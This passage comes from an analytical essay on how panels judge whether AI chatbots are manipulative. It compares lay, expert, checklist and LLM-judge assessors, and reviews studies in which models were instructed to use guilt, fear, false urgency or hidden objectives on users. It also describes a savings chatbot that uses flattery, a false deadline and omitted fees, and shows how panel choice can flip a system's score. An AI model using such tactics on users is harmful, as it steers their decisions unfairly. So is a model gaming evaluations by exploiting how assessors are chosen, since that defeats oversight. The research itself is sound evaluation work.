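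One reader of the post objected that philosophers are supposed to work out principles from their judgements about cases. Schwitzgebel replied that the problem is that the principle rests on judgements swayed by something the philosophers themselves would consider irrelevant, not that it comes after those judgements. The evidence for this is mixed. In the 2015 study, the order of the cases made no significant difference to whether philosophers accepted the doctrine (59% and 62%). But their views on a different principle, about harming someone face to face, did depend on whether they had read Push or Drop.

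A philosopher on a panel might likewise dislike the savings chatbot, call it manipulative, and only then pick a definition that supports her verdict. With seven or more to choose from, she would usually find one. Asking her to commit to a definition before she reads the transcript would make it harder to fit the definition to the verdict.

A simpler way for panels to guard against order effects is to have each assessor read the transcripts in a different random order. A mild transcript might look worse right after a shocking one, or better by contrast, but these effects should roughly cancel out across the panel. The trolley results suggest that a panel of philosophers needs this precaution about as much as a lay panel does.

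Experts' personalities, as well as irrelevant details of the case, may make their verdicts unstable. In *Persistent bias in expert judgments about free will and moral responsibility*, Schulz, Cokely and Feltz (2011) found that personality was related to judgements about free will even among people with verified expertise. Tobia and colleagues identify the trait as extraversion. If something similar is true of manipulation, two panels of equally qualified philosophers could reach different verdicts partly because their members differ in personality.

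### Is manipulation a technical concept?

Even if philosophers are swayed as easily as other people, their judgement might still be better if "manipulation" has a meaning that people have to learn. Statisticians, for instance, call a result "significant" if it would be unlikely to arise by chance when there is no real effect. If a survey found that most people think "significant" means "important", statisticians would keep their definition and conclude that most people don't know the technical term.

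Jongepier and Klenk, in *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation* (2022), raise the possibility that the concept of manipulation takes some expertise to grasp. If it does, it is unclear how much we can learn from surveys of lay people about what manipulation is or how bad it is. On that view, the ratings that Muir and colleagues and Dekker collected would show how people use the word, but would not help us much to decide whether the savings chatbot was manipulative.

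Jongepier and Klenk question whether philosophers can describe the ordinary concept of manipulation by consulting their own intuitions, though they don't say that the concept is technical. Philosophers who use this method usually claim to be describing "our" concept, but their intuitions may be peculiar to philosophers, or to educated people in rich Western countries. Surveys can at least include a wider range of people.

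The comparison with statistics also fails because philosophers have not agreed on what "manipulation" means. Statisticians largely agree on what "significant" means, so other people can get it wrong. Philosophers also use ordinary speech as evidence, for instance when they reject a definition of manipulation because it excludes guilt trips. Anyone who thinks lay usage is irrelevant would have to give up that kind of argument, and would then find it harder to say why such a definition is wrong.

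When philosophers claim to describe the ordinary concept, surveys can test that claim. Sytsma and colleagues give an example from the debate about free will. The philosopher Robert Kane had asserted that most ordinary people start out believing that free will is incompatible with determinism, the view that earlier events fix everything that happens. But when researchers asked people about particular actions in a deterministic world, most said that the person had acted freely. Later studies found that more abstract questions produced more of the answers Kane expected. The surveys showed that the matter was less obvious than Kane had thought, though they did not settle it.

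Sytsma and colleagues note that some philosophers use cases to study what a word means, while others want to know about the thing it refers to. Even a perfect survey of what people mean by "manipulation" would not show what is wrong with manipulating someone, or whether people are right to object to it.

Whether expertise helps also depends on whether calling something manipulation already condemns it. Philosophers call a concept "thick" if it both describes and evaluates, as "kind" does. Jongepier and Klenk give arguments for and against manipulation being thick. We associate manipulation with deceiving people and using them for one's own benefit, which both seem bad. But we might admire a politician who skilfully manipulates a heckler into silence instead of having security remove him, an example they take from Allen Wood. Wood also points out that when someone asks what is wrong with social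 media, "it's manipulative" seems to be an informative answer. It would be much less informative if "manipulative" already meant something like "wrongly influential".

If manipulation is a thick concept, an assessor has to make a moral judgement to apply it, and the trolley studies give little reason to think that philosophers make steadier moral judgements than anyone else. If it is purely descriptive, recognising manipulation might be more like recognising a type of argument, which training could plausibly improve, but that training would not settle whether the manipulation was acceptable.

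The trolley experiments compared philosophers with lay people on moral questions other than manipulation, and none of the studies of manipulation discussed here compared the two groups. So we don't know whether philosophers and lay people would call the same things manipulative, or whether philosophers' verdicts would be more stable. Giving both groups stories like Gorin's and Cohen's, in different orders and wordings, could show how far they disagree and how much order and wording change each group's verdicts, but not whose concept is correct.

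## Do lay and expert assessors reach different verdicts on the same conversations?

The most direct evidence comes from Google DeepMind, where Akbulut and colleagues had crowd workers and university professors look for manipulative tactics in an AI model's replies. Crowd workers are paid to do short online tasks, and researchers often use them as a sample of ordinary people. Akbulut and colleagues wanted to check whether an LLM judge could do the same job, so their results show only a little about how the two groups differ. Studies of empathy, emotional support and abusive language compare lay people with experts more fully, but none concerns manipulation, so they are only analogies.

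The labelling was part of a much larger study, with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India. In the public policy part, some participants discussed a proposal, such as letting police use live facial recognition, with a model instructed to win them over to one side. The model was also instructed to use manipulative tactics with some of these participants, but was given only the goal with the rest. Another group read cards with arguments instead of talking to the model.

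### Eight tactics chosen by experts

The annotators labelled individual replies, not whole conversations. They decided whether a reply contained a particular manipulative cue, meaning a named tactic that assessors look for in a message. There were eight cues:

- **Appeals to guilt:** making the person feel that she has done wrong, or would do wrong by not acting.
- **Appeals to fear:** exaggerating real dangers or inventing new ones.
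- **Othering and maligning:** attributing bad qualities to an outside group, or blaming it unfairly.
- **Doubt in the environment:** undermining trust in what other people, institutions or the news say.
- **Doubt in perception:** making the person question her own memory, abilities or point of view.
- **False promises:** offering a reward that is very unlikely to arrive.
- **Social conformity pressure:** pushing the person to follow the norms of a group.
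- **False urgency or scarcity:** pressing for a decision by stressing limited time or supply.

All eight cues come from El-Sayed and colleagues' catalogue of persuasive mechanisms. Akbulut and colleagues consulted academics in psychology, sociology, political science and economics, then kept the cues that seemed most important for detecting threats to people's ability to deliberate.

Experts had therefore helped to decide what counted as manipulation before any crowd worker labelled a reply. A crowd worker who thought flattery was manipulative had no cue for it, and one who saw nothing wrong with guilt trips was still supposed to mark them. If lay and expert annotators agree in an exercise like this, it shows that they can recognise the same tactics, but they may still have different concepts of manipulation.

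In the savings transcript, only the false deadline matches one of the eight cues. Assessors who followed the list would agree that the compliment, the reminder and the omission of losses and fees match none of them, whatever their own opinion of those tactics.

Assessors who share a concept of manipulation can also disagree about how to apply the definitions. To identify an appeal to fear, an assessor has to know whether a claim is exaggerated. A warning that facial recognition leads police to arrest innocent people may seem like useful information to an assessor who has read about such arrests, and like scaremongering to one who hasn't. The definition of false urgency, read literally, covers real deadlines as well as invented ones, so two careful assessors could disagree about whether to mark a real one.

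### Clear examples and edge cases

To test the LLM judge, Akbulut and colleagues collected 499 replies from 271 conversations, some with real people and some with simulated ones. Crowd workers supplied 5,401 labels, and outside experts and the researchers added more. Each reply had to be checked for eight cues, so if the crowd's labels were evenly spread, each cue in a reply would get fewer than 1.5 of them, too few for a majority vote.

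The professors labelled clear examples, two to five for each cue. The judge agreed with them 94.8% of the time. It found 93.8% of the cues they had marked, and 92.8% of the cues it marked matched theirs.

Another set, meant to be difficult, contained up to 100 replies per cue that an earlier version of the judge had flagged, so it had many borderline cases and no obvious negatives. Two people labelled each reply using written definitions and examples. An updated version of the judge agreed with the human labels only 57.3% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

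Both the raters and the replies changed between the two results, so the drop in agreement from 95% to 57% doesn't measure a gap between experts and other people. Professors might have disagreed with the judge just as often about the borderline replies, and crowd workers might have agreed with it about the clear ones. The 57% also doesn't show whether the judge or the people flagged more, because the judge could have reached that figure either by applying the definitions consistently but cautiously and missing cues that people saw, or by flagging cues that they didn't see.

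The exercise shows that a judge with written definitions can identify blatant tactics much as the professors do. The judge has no professional training in manipulation, so there is some reason to expect that lay assessors given the same definitions could identify them too. If so, lay and expert panels would differ mainly over borderline replies. But the professors labelled only a small set of examples chosen for their clarity, so we can't tell from their labels how much the panels would disagree about a typical conversation.

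Akbulut and colleagues used the judge only on the policy conversations, because they had validated it only on those. The study therefore has no cue counts for the part most like the savings transcript, in which participants divided imaginary money between a safe fund and a risky one while the model argued for one of them.

### Ratings without a list of tactics

The participants in the policy conversations also rated the model, without a list of cues to look for. The judge found at least one cue in 30.3% of the model's replies when its instructions called for manipulation, compared with 8.8% when they didn't. Participants found the two versions equally helpful, with averages of 4.24 and 4.25 out of 5, but they found the version with manipulative instructions slightly less balanced (3.50 compared with 3.70) and slightly less concerned with helping them decide well (3.50 compared with 3.64).

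The participants were the targets of the influence, and each saw only one version of the model. An outside assessor told to look for guilt trips would probably notice more. But the result suggests that the same panel could judge a conversation much more mildly if asked for a general impression than if asked about specific tactics.

A panel that judged by effects would also see little difference between the two versions. Both changed more people's minds about policy than the cards did, but the version with manipulative instructions was not significantly more persuasive than the other. Conversations with appeals to guilt or fear tended to change fewer minds, while those that maligned other groups or cast doubt on outside information tended to change more. Perhaps people notice guilt trips and resist them, which would fit Muir and colleagues' finding that people think guilt-tripping is fairly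 easy to see through. These are only correlations, though, and the model may have resorted to guilt and fear with the people who were hardest to persuade.

### Lay raters see more kindness

The closest parallel to a panel reading transcripts is a study of empathy. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth et al., 2025) used 200 text conversations in which one person described a personal problem and another offered support. Three experts and a varying number of crowd workers answered the same 21 questions about the conversations, such as how far the supporter had dismissed the other person's emotions.

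Experts and crowd workers sometimes read the same reply in opposite ways. In 48% of the conversations that the experts found dismissive, at least one crowd worker thought the supporter had validated the person's emotions or shown understanding. No two experts disagreed in this way. In one conversation, the supporter replied that we all wish things were different. The experts thought this dismissed the person's feelings by treating her trouble as something everyone goes through. Of four crowd workers, one agreed with the experts, one thought the reply validated her emotions, one thought it showed understanding, and one thought it encouraged her to say more.

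The 48% sounds worse than it is, because a single crowd worker can put a conversation in that group, and most of these conversations had about three crowd workers. If each independently had a 20% chance of reading a dismissive reply as kind, at least one of three would do so about half the time, but a majority would do so only about 10% of the time. The figure also comes from just 50 conversations, only some of which were dismissive.

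There is better evidence that the two groups' average ratings generally differ. Crowd workers gave higher ratings than experts on 18 of the 21 questions. In one set of conversations, crowd workers found strong signs in 50% of cases that the supporter understood the person's feelings, while experts found them in 20%.

*What Users Cannot See*, a study of emotional support, suggests something similar about replies written by AI. Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 reply to Reddit posts by people venting or asking for advice. They distinguished soothing a user from endorsing her view of what happened or who was to blame. For example, if a user writes that her sister cancelled dinner out of spite, "that must have hurt" soothes her, while "she clearly wanted to punish you" endorses her explanation. Endorsement is a little like the compliment in the savings transcript, since both are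 pleasant to hear and may push a person further the way she already leans.

Two clinically trained raters and 94 American adults assessed the replies, with about three lay raters per reply. A majority of the lay raters noticed 18 of the 30 endorsements that both experts had marked, or 60%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 42% to 75%. Where both experts found no endorsement, lay raters agreed 86% of the time. They were more likely to over-report soothing. They noticed 86% of the soothing that the experts had marked, but also saw it in 41% of the cases where both experts found none.

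The lay raters in both studies readily saw kindness, but those in the emotional support study were less likely to notice a behaviour that can come with it. If lay assessors of manipulation are similar, they might accept the savings chatbot's compliment as encouragement. But they might be more suspicious than those raters, because they would be looking for manipulation rather than empathy.

GPT-5.6 endorsed users' views more often when told to reply as a close friend than as a therapist. The lay raters' general approval didn't reflect this difference either, since they found the friend's replies about as helpful as the therapist's (2.87 and 2.78 on a scale from 0 to 4). Outsiders' approval may therefore be little better than users' own as evidence that an AI influenced someone fairly.

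### When combining lay ratings helps

Lay people came much closer to experts in a study of abusive language. In *Understanding and Analyzing Inappropriately Targeting Language in Online Discourse*, Barbarestani, Maks and Vossen (2025) examined whether comments from banned Reddit forums inappropriately targeted a person or group. Five crowd workers labelled each comment, and the majority decided the crowd's label. The three researchers served as the experts, labelling 39 of the threads and settling their differences by discussion and majority vote.

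The table compares the three analogies using kappa, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. For the first two rows, the researchers used a version of kappa that counts near misses on a rating scale as partial agreement.

| Task | Experts with each other | Lay raters with experts | How lay raters differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy (median of 21 questions) | 0.58 | 0.33 | Higher ratings on 18 questions |
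| Endorsement in emotional support | 0.40 | 0.41 | Missed 40% of clear cases |
| Targeting in Reddit comments | 0.58 | 0.58 | Flagged slightly more |

Kumar and colleagues also give a figure of 0.20 for agreement between lay raters and experts, but their detailed results support 0.33.

In the last two rows, lay raters agreed with experts about as well as experts agreed with each other. This comparison somewhat favours the lay raters, because the lay-expert figures compare the two groups' combined ratings, which have less random variation than the individual ratings used for the expert figures.

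Individually, the lay raters were much less consistent. Pairs of crowd workers in the Reddit study had an average kappa of 0.36, and lay raters in the emotional support study scored just 0.08 on a related measure of agreement about endorsement. An average of three ratings that inconsistent is still mostly noise, so it could hardly have agreed with the experts much better than it did, even if everyone had the same concept of endorsement. The low agreement between lay raters and experts on endorsement is therefore weak evidence that their concepts differ. The experts' own agreement about endorsement is also very uncertain, because it was measured with only two people and 60 replies.

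Combining ratings helps when assessors make different mistakes, because the mistakes tend to cancel out. If five assessors each have an independent 70% chance of being right, their majority is right about 84% of the time. But if a shared tendency, such as seeing kindness everywhere, lowers each assessor's chance to 40%, the majority is right only about 32% of the time. Shared tendencies may be why averaging the crowd's ratings did not close the gap in the empathy study, and why a majority of lay raters still missed many endorsements.

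The Reddit comments came from hostile forums, where many of the insults were obvious, and this may also have helped the two groups agree. The experts on average flagged 134 of 248 comments and the crowd workers 141. When Barbarestani and colleagues counted a thread as targeting if it contained at least one such comment, experts flagged about 35 of the 39 threads and crowd workers 36. Under this rule, panels can look very similar even if they disagree about many comments. Panels that called a conversation manipulative because of a single bad move could show the same kind of agreement.

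### A missed tactic or a different concept?

The number of raters can explain why individual lay assessors look inconsistent, but not why lay raters in the empathy study leaned so consistently in one direction. Different instructions don't easily explain that either, because crowd workers and experts answered the same questions with little or no training. In one set of conversations, crowd workers' ratings still differed from the experts' after an hour's training.

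Kumar and colleagues suggest that crowd workers judged what the supporter seemed to intend, while experts judged what the supporter wrote. If so, the two groups used different criteria, and a crowd worker could notice that a reply was clumsy but still give the supporter credit for trying. The researchers did not test this, however, and they allow that crowd workers may simply have put in less effort. The four crowd workers who read one reply in four different ways didn't seem to share any criterion.

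Judging by intentions could make lay assessors stricter as well as more lenient. If they knew about the company's instruction to the savings chatbot, they might judge its friendly moves more harshly than experts who looked only at its words.

The gap on endorsements is more naturally explained by lay raters missing the tactic. They had a description of each behaviour and had to say whether it was present, not whether it was bad. But Chi and colleagues gave them an adapted version of the experts' guidelines, so the change in wording may explain some of the gap. Both experts had marked each positive case, so these cases should have been easier to find than most.

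In the Reddit study, experts and crowd workers reached similar totals but applied the categories somewhat differently. Annotators who flagged a comment also recorded what kind of person or group it targeted. On average, experts chose disability about 21 times and crowd workers about 12 times, while crowd workers chose "other" almost twice as often as experts did. The guidelines gave "moron" as an example of targeting disability, but crowd workers may have considered it an ordinary insult. If so, the two groups would have agreed that a comment was inappropriate but disagreed about why.

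The experts disagreed about criteria too, although they had refined the guidelines together over several rounds of discussion. One comment claimed that a recent statement by Hillary Clinton was no accidental slip. Some experts thought it targeted her inappropriately, while others thought it only discussed a public figure. They also disagreed about sarcasm and comments with too little context. Since the people who wrote the guidelines disagreed about what was inappropriate, not every difference between lay people and experts can be a lay mistake.

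Lay raters may have been more accurate than experts on questions about how a reply would make the person who received it feel, such as whether she would feel understood. For nine of these questions in the empathy study, Kumar and colleagues also had ratings from the people who had asked for support. On six of the nine, crowd workers came closer to those ratings than the experts did, with a median kappa of 0.33 compared with 0.11. Kumar and colleagues warn that crowd workers and the people who asked for support may both have given generous ratings out of politeness, which would make the two groups look alike. If the result is real, lay assessors might be better than experts at judging how the woman in the savings transcript took the compliment, but not at judging whether the chatbot should have given it.

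## How far can the instructions and the choice of assessors move an AI system's score?

A system's score here is the share of its conversations that a panel calls manipulative. Whoever organises the panel chooses the questions and the assessors, and either choice can change the score without any change to the system. Lay people and experts, for example, can disagree even when they answer the same questions about the same replies.

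### An open question, a definition or a checklist

An organiser can let assessors decide for themselves what "manipulative" means, or give them a definition or a list of tactics to look for. None of the manipulation studies discussed here randomly assigned assessors to these formats, so the best evidence is an experiment on hate speech. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20, and every group labelled the same 200 Twitter posts. One group said whether they personally felt a post was hateful. The other two said whether it met the criteria for hate speech, one with a short definition and the other with that definition and detailed guidelines.

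| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Personal opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Fleiss' kappa is a version of kappa for more than two raters. The short definition did not improve agreement, and the annotators who had it disagreed about much the same posts as those who gave their own opinion. Röttger and colleagues conclude that people with little instruction tend to rely on their own views. If the same is true of judging manipulation, a one-sentence definition at the top of a form would leave lay assessors using their folk concept, while a long manual would largely replace it with the organiser's concept.

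The guidelines changed which posts people agreed on more than how many they called hateful, so an organiser who compared only the totals would have seen almost no difference. If the agreement figures are averages over pairs of annotators, they and the kappas together imply that the first two groups used their more common label about 80% of the time, and the group with detailed guidelines about 83%.

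Guidelines on manipulation could move the total much further, because definitions of manipulation vary widely in breadth. *Boosting Large Language Models for Mental Manipulation Detection* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines it as any use of language to change or control someone's psychological state or perception for the manipulator's benefit. This definition does not mention deception, pressure or bypassed reasoning, so read literally, it applies to an honest salesman who explains why his product is good. All four moves in the savings transcript would count if the assessor knew the company stood to gain. However, the definition would not cover even the invented deadline if the chatbot had made it up for the woman's own good.

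Checklists differ just as much. The cues that Akbulut and colleagues used cover only one of the four moves, the false deadline. The instructions to human annotators in *But what is your honest answer?* (2025) list both artificial time pressure and "false transparency", which means seeming open while concealing important details. That describes the missing losses and fees quite well. An assessor could therefore find one tactic or two in the same transcript, depending on which list she used.

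Those instructions combine all three formats. They ask which of several responses is the most manipulative, explain manipulation as being more biased, more dishonest and less objective, and list types of manipulative behaviour, which they describe as incomplete. This makes it hard to know which part an annotator relied on. Asking which response is most manipulative also can't produce a score for a system, because annotators have to pick one even if all the responses are honest.

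A longer checklist can also raise a system's score when a single cue is enough to flag a reply, as it was in Akbulut and colleagues' study. Suppose assessors wrongly see each tactic in 2% of a completely honest system's replies, and these mistakes are independent. They would flag about 15% of the replies (1 − 0.98⁸) with eight tactics on the list, and about 29% with 17. The longer list would also catch more real manipulation, but the organiser couldn't tell from the score alone how much of the increase came from mistakes.

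Naming tactics may also make people more critical of a conversation as a whole. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had 488 people seek advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden objective. Some used an interface that pointed out and explained manipulative tactics in the chatbot's messages and named the hidden incentives behind them. This group judged the advice more biased and the chatbot less ethical and less reliable than the other participants did, and their beliefs moved 78% less towards the chatbot's objective.

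These participants were users rather than outside assessors, and the interface found the tactics for them. It also showed them incentives that a checklist wouldn't reveal, so the experiment can't show how much naming the tactics contributed. Smith and colleagues interviewed twelve people while designing the interface, and those interviews suggest that names help most with subtle tactics. One person had felt pushed by the chatbot but couldn't say how until labels appeared under its messages. But the early version of the chatbot was often so blatant that people recognised the manipulation without help, and then the labels added little.

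### Training and screening

Researchers who label conversations for manipulation usually choose and train their annotators as well as giving them a definition. This selection and training can build a concept of manipulation into the labels, as two projects from 2025 did in different ways.

For *SELF-PERCEPT* (Khanna, Seth and colleagues, 2025), five undergraduates labeled 220 conversations from the reality show *Survivor*. They said whether each one contained "any elements of mental manipulation" and, if so, chose from a list of 11 techniques. A majority vote decided the final label.

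The students had learned what counts as manipulation before they answered the yes-or-no question. The researchers preferred applicants with experience of psychology or linguistics, held training sessions with examples of manipulation, and supplied a manual that defined each technique, including "persuasion/seduction". A student who followed the manual might therefore call something manipulation that O'Keefe would call persuasion. Because the question included the word "any", one manipulative remark was enough for a yes.

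Even so, the students agreed only moderately, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.429. Khanna and colleagues calculated this over 12 labels, the 11 techniques and "non-manipulative", so it doesn't measure how well the students agreed on the yes-or-no question. Two students who both said yes but named different techniques would have counted as disagreeing.

In one account of their feedback, the students found feigned innocence fairly easy to identify and intimidation hard, yet they agreed more about intimidation. They also said that non-manipulative conversations gave them a baseline, and that without it they might have labelled too much as manipulation. A panel that reads only suspicious transcripts might likewise become too ready to object, or it might get used to bad behaviour and object less.

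Gao and colleagues also recruited students, but tested them after training. Each candidate labelled 100 dialogues from an existing collection, *MentalManip* (2024), and had to match at least 85% of its labels. The twelve who passed then worked in four groups of three on short dialogues from web videos, using the broad definition quoted above.

A test like this counts every disagreement with the existing labels as a mistake, so it removes careful candidates who have a different concept of manipulation along with careless ones. Suppose the existing labels treat flattery as manipulative and one candidate doesn't. If 20 of the 100 test dialogues contain flattery and nothing else objectionable, she can match at most 80 labels and will fail, while someone who shares the designers' concept but misreads 15 dialogues will pass.

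*MentalManip* took its list of techniques from earlier work on psychological manipulation and applied it to film dialogue. Gao and colleagues then used the collection in choosing their annotators, and used its key phrases to help pick which web-video dialogues to label, so the same concept of manipulation influenced both choices. The annotators were lay people in the sense that they didn't study manipulation professionally, but their labels are poor evidence of what untrained people would say.

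The twelve still disagreed often. All three members of a group gave the same answer for 3,355 of the 5,000 dialogues (67%), and Fleiss' kappa was 0.52. Gao and colleagues had started with 9,401 dialogues and removed what they considered low-quality labels. The kappa describes agreement after that filtering, since the published counts for the final 5,000 reproduce it, so agreement may have been lower at first.

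Screening may not be why agreement was 0.52 rather than 0.429, because the two projects also used different dialogues, definitions and numbers of labels. To measure the effect of screening, researchers would have to keep the candidates who failed and compare their labels with those of the candidates who passed.

### Language models as assessors

An organiser might use an LLM judge to avoid recruiting human assessors, but she must still choose a model. Gao and colleagues also tested general-purpose models on dialogues where all three annotators had agreed. Their published results can be used to estimate how many dialogues each model flagged.

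| Labeller | Everyday dialogues flagged | Courtroom dialogues flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Existing human labels | 70% | 61% |
| GPT-5 Chat | 92% | 30% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 67% | 25% |

Swapping one model for the other would move the score for everyday dialogues by 25 percentage points. GPT-5 Chat flagged far more everyday dialogues than the annotators did, but only about half as many courtroom dialogues, so an organiser couldn't correct its scores by subtracting a fixed amount.

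Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged about as many everyday dialogues as the human annotators did, but it agreed with them on only 63% of individual dialogues. It missed many that they had flagged and flagged about as many that they hadn't. On the *MentalManip* dialogues, the four general-purpose models in the study matched between 72% and 75% of the labels, so none would have passed the test given to the human annotators. All four date from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may do better. Even a model that matched those labels perfectly, though, would only have learned one team's concept of manipulation.

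### Two systems that change places

A calculation shows how the choice of assessors could reverse a ranking. Suppose two AI systems each use one questionable tactic in every conversation. System A reminds users that an offer is scarce or about to end. System B reminds them of earlier commitments, as the savings chatbot did when it brought up the woman's wish to be bolder.

Muir and colleagues' cluster analysis gives a rough idea of how lay people might react. The manipulative-coercive group included 48 of the 154 ratings of scarcity reminders (31%) and 95 of the 157 ratings of reminders of commitments (61%). This example treats these shares as the chance that one lay assessor objects to the habit.

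A panel of nine decides by majority, so at least five members have to object. If p is the chance that one member objects and the members judge independently, the chance that exactly k of them object is

C(9, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)⁹⁻ᵏ,

where C(9, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from nine. Adding up the results for five to nine objections gives the chance that the panel condemns a conversation.

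| Assessors who object | System A (p = 0.31) | System B (p = 0.61) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8% | 25% |
| 6 | 3% | 25% |
| 7 | Under 1% | 17% |
| 8 or 9 | Under 1% | 7% |
| Panel condemns | 11% | 74% |

The lay panel would condemn about one in nine of System A's conversations and three in four of System B's. Suppose nine other assessors use a checklist like Akbulut and colleagues', which includes false urgency or scarcity but not reminders of commitments. If they apply it strictly and the scarcity is false, they will condemn every conversation with System A and none with System B. A company could therefore make either system look better by choosing the panel.

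Majority voting also exaggerates how differently lay assessors judge the two systems. Individual assessors object to System B 29 percentage points more often than to System A, but the panel as a whole objects 63 points more often. With a panel of three, the difference would be 42 points. Reporting the average share of assessors who objected would avoid this.

### How much the example can bear

The weakest step is treating the cluster shares as votes, because a rating in the manipulative-coercive group wasn't an objection to the technique. The same method leads to the absurd result that the imaginary panel would condemn giving logical reasons more often than it would condemn scarcity. Logical reasons had 36% of their ratings in that group, so the panel would condemn them 19% of the time.

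The order of the two systems is more believable than the exact percentages. Participants also rated reminders of commitments as more harmful and further from persuasion than reminders of scarcity. Sampling error alone probably wouldn't reverse the order either, because given the number of ratings, the panel's figure could be from about 4% to 24% for System A and from 57% to 88% for System B.

However, Muir and colleagues' participants didn't know whether the scarcity was real, and knowing that it was false could reverse the ranking. If lay assessors learned that System A had invented its deadlines, the share who objected would only have to roughly double, from 31% to just over 61%, for System A to rank worse. That seems quite possible, given how strongly Sommers's participants disapproved of lying. The lay and checklist panels would then agree on the ranking, and their earlier disagreement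 would have come from a difference in information rather than in their concepts of manipulation.

Real assessors aren't independent either. They may share a suspicion of salesmanship, or all miss the same tactic. If all nine always agreed, the panel would judge as one person does, condemning 31% of System A's conversations and 61% of System B's. Partial agreement would give figures between these and the original 11% and 74%. System B would still be condemned more often, but the gap would be smaller.

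### Voting rules and mixed panels

If both systems show their habits in every conversation, the panel will condemn more of System B's conversations than System A's however many votes are required, because each lay assessor is more likely to object to System B. But the number of votes required changes how large the difference looks. If six of the nine assessors have to object, the panel condemns 3% of System A's conversations and 50% of System B's. If one objection is enough, it condemns 96% of System A's and nearly all of System B's.

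The voting rule can reverse the order of two systems if one system's habit appears more often than the other's. Suppose System A still mentions scarcity in every conversation, while System B brings up earlier commitments in only one conversation in ten and does nothing else that assessors object to. Under a simple majority, System A looks worse, with 11% of its conversations judged manipulative compared with 7% for System B. If six votes are needed, System B looks worse, with 5% compared with 3% for System A. The order changes because a stricter rule removes most of the verdicts against a habit that few people mind, but a smaller share of those against a habit that many people mind.

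Mixing the two kinds of assessor can have an even larger effect. The table shows the original case, in which both systems show their habits in every conversation and five votes decide, but with some of the nine lay assessors replaced by people who strictly apply the checklist. These people therefore always object to System A and never to System B.

| Checklist assessors on the panel | System A condemned | System B condemned |
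|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11% | 74% |
| 1 | 22% | 61% |
| 2 | 38% | 43% |
| 3 | 60% | 24% |
| 4 | 85% | 8% |
| 5 or more | 100% | 0% |

The ranking reverses when the third checklist assessor joins, even though six of the nine assessors still use the folk concept. The three checklist assessors can reverse it because they always vote together, while the lay assessors split. Adding three philosophers with different accounts of manipulation wouldn't necessarily have the same effect, because they would split too.

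Readers couldn't tell from the panel's combined verdict that three people had changed the result. An organiser could show this by publishing the checklist assessors' votes separately from the lay assessors' votes.

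## Whose concept of manipulation should a panel apply?

A panel's organiser can't avoid choosing a concept of manipulation. If she leaves the word undefined, lay assessors will use the folk concept, and as few as three checklist users on a panel of nine can change which of two systems looks worse. She could defend the folk concept, adopt an expert definition, or write one to suit the verdict's purpose.

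The choice affects the score, and it may also affect how systems are designed. Klenk compares conceptions of manipulation to searchlights, because each reveals some kinds of influence and leaves others in the dark. Designers who think of manipulation as hidden influence will look for things users can't see, while designers who think of it as social pressure will look for guilt trips. He expects the two teams to build different systems.

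### The case for the ordinary concept

"Manipulative" is an accusation, and it gets its force from how people ordinarily use the word. If a newspaper reports that a panel found a chatbot manipulative, readers will assume the chatbot did something they would object to. If the panel had used Cohen's concept, under which putting a nervous user at ease can count as manipulation, the report would mislead its readers even though the panel had applied that concept correctly.

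Most people whom chatbots influence are also lay people, and they know the conventions that determine how much influence is acceptable. The same compliment can mean different things coming from a friend, a salesman or a doctor. These conventions are unwritten, and philosophers learn them the same way everyone else does.

Another argument is that people can use a public standard only if they can recognise a breach of it. According to the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), anyone with grounds to suspect a breach of the EU's AI Act can complain to the responsible authority. That right would help users little if they needed training to tell when a chatbot had manipulated them.

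The main objection to using lay judgment is that some influence works because it seems harmless. Muir and colleagues' participants thought flattery did almost no harm, and lay raters of emotional support often missed replies that endorsed a user's view. A system that relied on warmth and agreement might steer many people without a lay panel objecting.

Defenders of the lay concept can reply that failing to notice a tactic is different from not objecting to it. If lay assessors don't notice that the savings chatbot left out the fees, someone can tell them, and they can then apply their own concept to the full facts. This reply is good for lies and omissions but weaker for the compliment, which everyone can already see.

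Critics then have to say what the lay assessors have overlooked, which might be how well the compliment works. Suppose a trial found that 30% of users switched funds without the compliment and 40% with it. An assessor who changed her mind on learning this had lacked a relevant fact. If she still saw nothing wrong, critics could call her mistaken only by assuming that their own concept is the right one, which is the point in dispute.

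The lay concept has a second problem, which more information wouldn't solve. Niker and colleagues' participants found influence less manipulative when it came from someone who shared their worldview. Few people would want a panel to judge a chatbot more leniently because the panel's members agreed with the chatbot's politics. An organiser could correct for this by choosing assessors with a range of views, but she would then already be deciding which parts of the lay concept should count.

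She also has to decide whose folk concept to apply. Jongepier and Klenk warn that intuitions about concepts may differ between places and change over time. The only detailed ratings of influence techniques come from the UK, but a chatbot may have users all over the world.

### The case for an expert concept

The best argument for an expert concept is that experts can state their criteria. A company told that six of nine lay assessors called a conversation manipulative learns only that most of them disliked something. If a panel instead finds an invented deadline under a published definition of false urgency, the company can fix the fault or prove that the offer did close that night. Another panel can apply the same definition a year later, so the two scores are comparable. Detailed guidelines also greatly increased agreement among annotators in Röttger and colleagues' hate-speech experiment.

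Experts also know about tactics that few people would think to look for, such as leading someone to a decision through steps that each seem reasonable.

But experts disagree about what manipulation is, and an organiser can't tell from their expertise which of them to follow. Klenk imagines a digital health assistant that looks at a user's recent purchases and tells him he should be ashamed of a meal he ordered. Someone who defines manipulation as hidden influence would probably not object to the remark, since the user can see what the assistant is doing, but someone who defines it as pressure would. Someone who defines it as trickery would object only if the meal was nothing to be ashamed of.

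An expert can explain what follows from each definition of manipulation. But she has no special authority on whether a health app may shame people into eating better, because that depends on how much health matters compared with self-respect.

One reply is that experts agree about the clear cases, even if those cases share no single condition. Jongepier and Klenk think there are such cases, including Othello's. They adapt a remark by the philosopher Sophie Grace Chappell that geologists can study mountains although nobody can say exactly where a hill becomes a mountain. This reply is a good defence of research on manipulation, but it doesn't help a panel much, because clear cases hardly need a panel, and the boundary matters a great deal once a fine or a product launch depends on the verdict.

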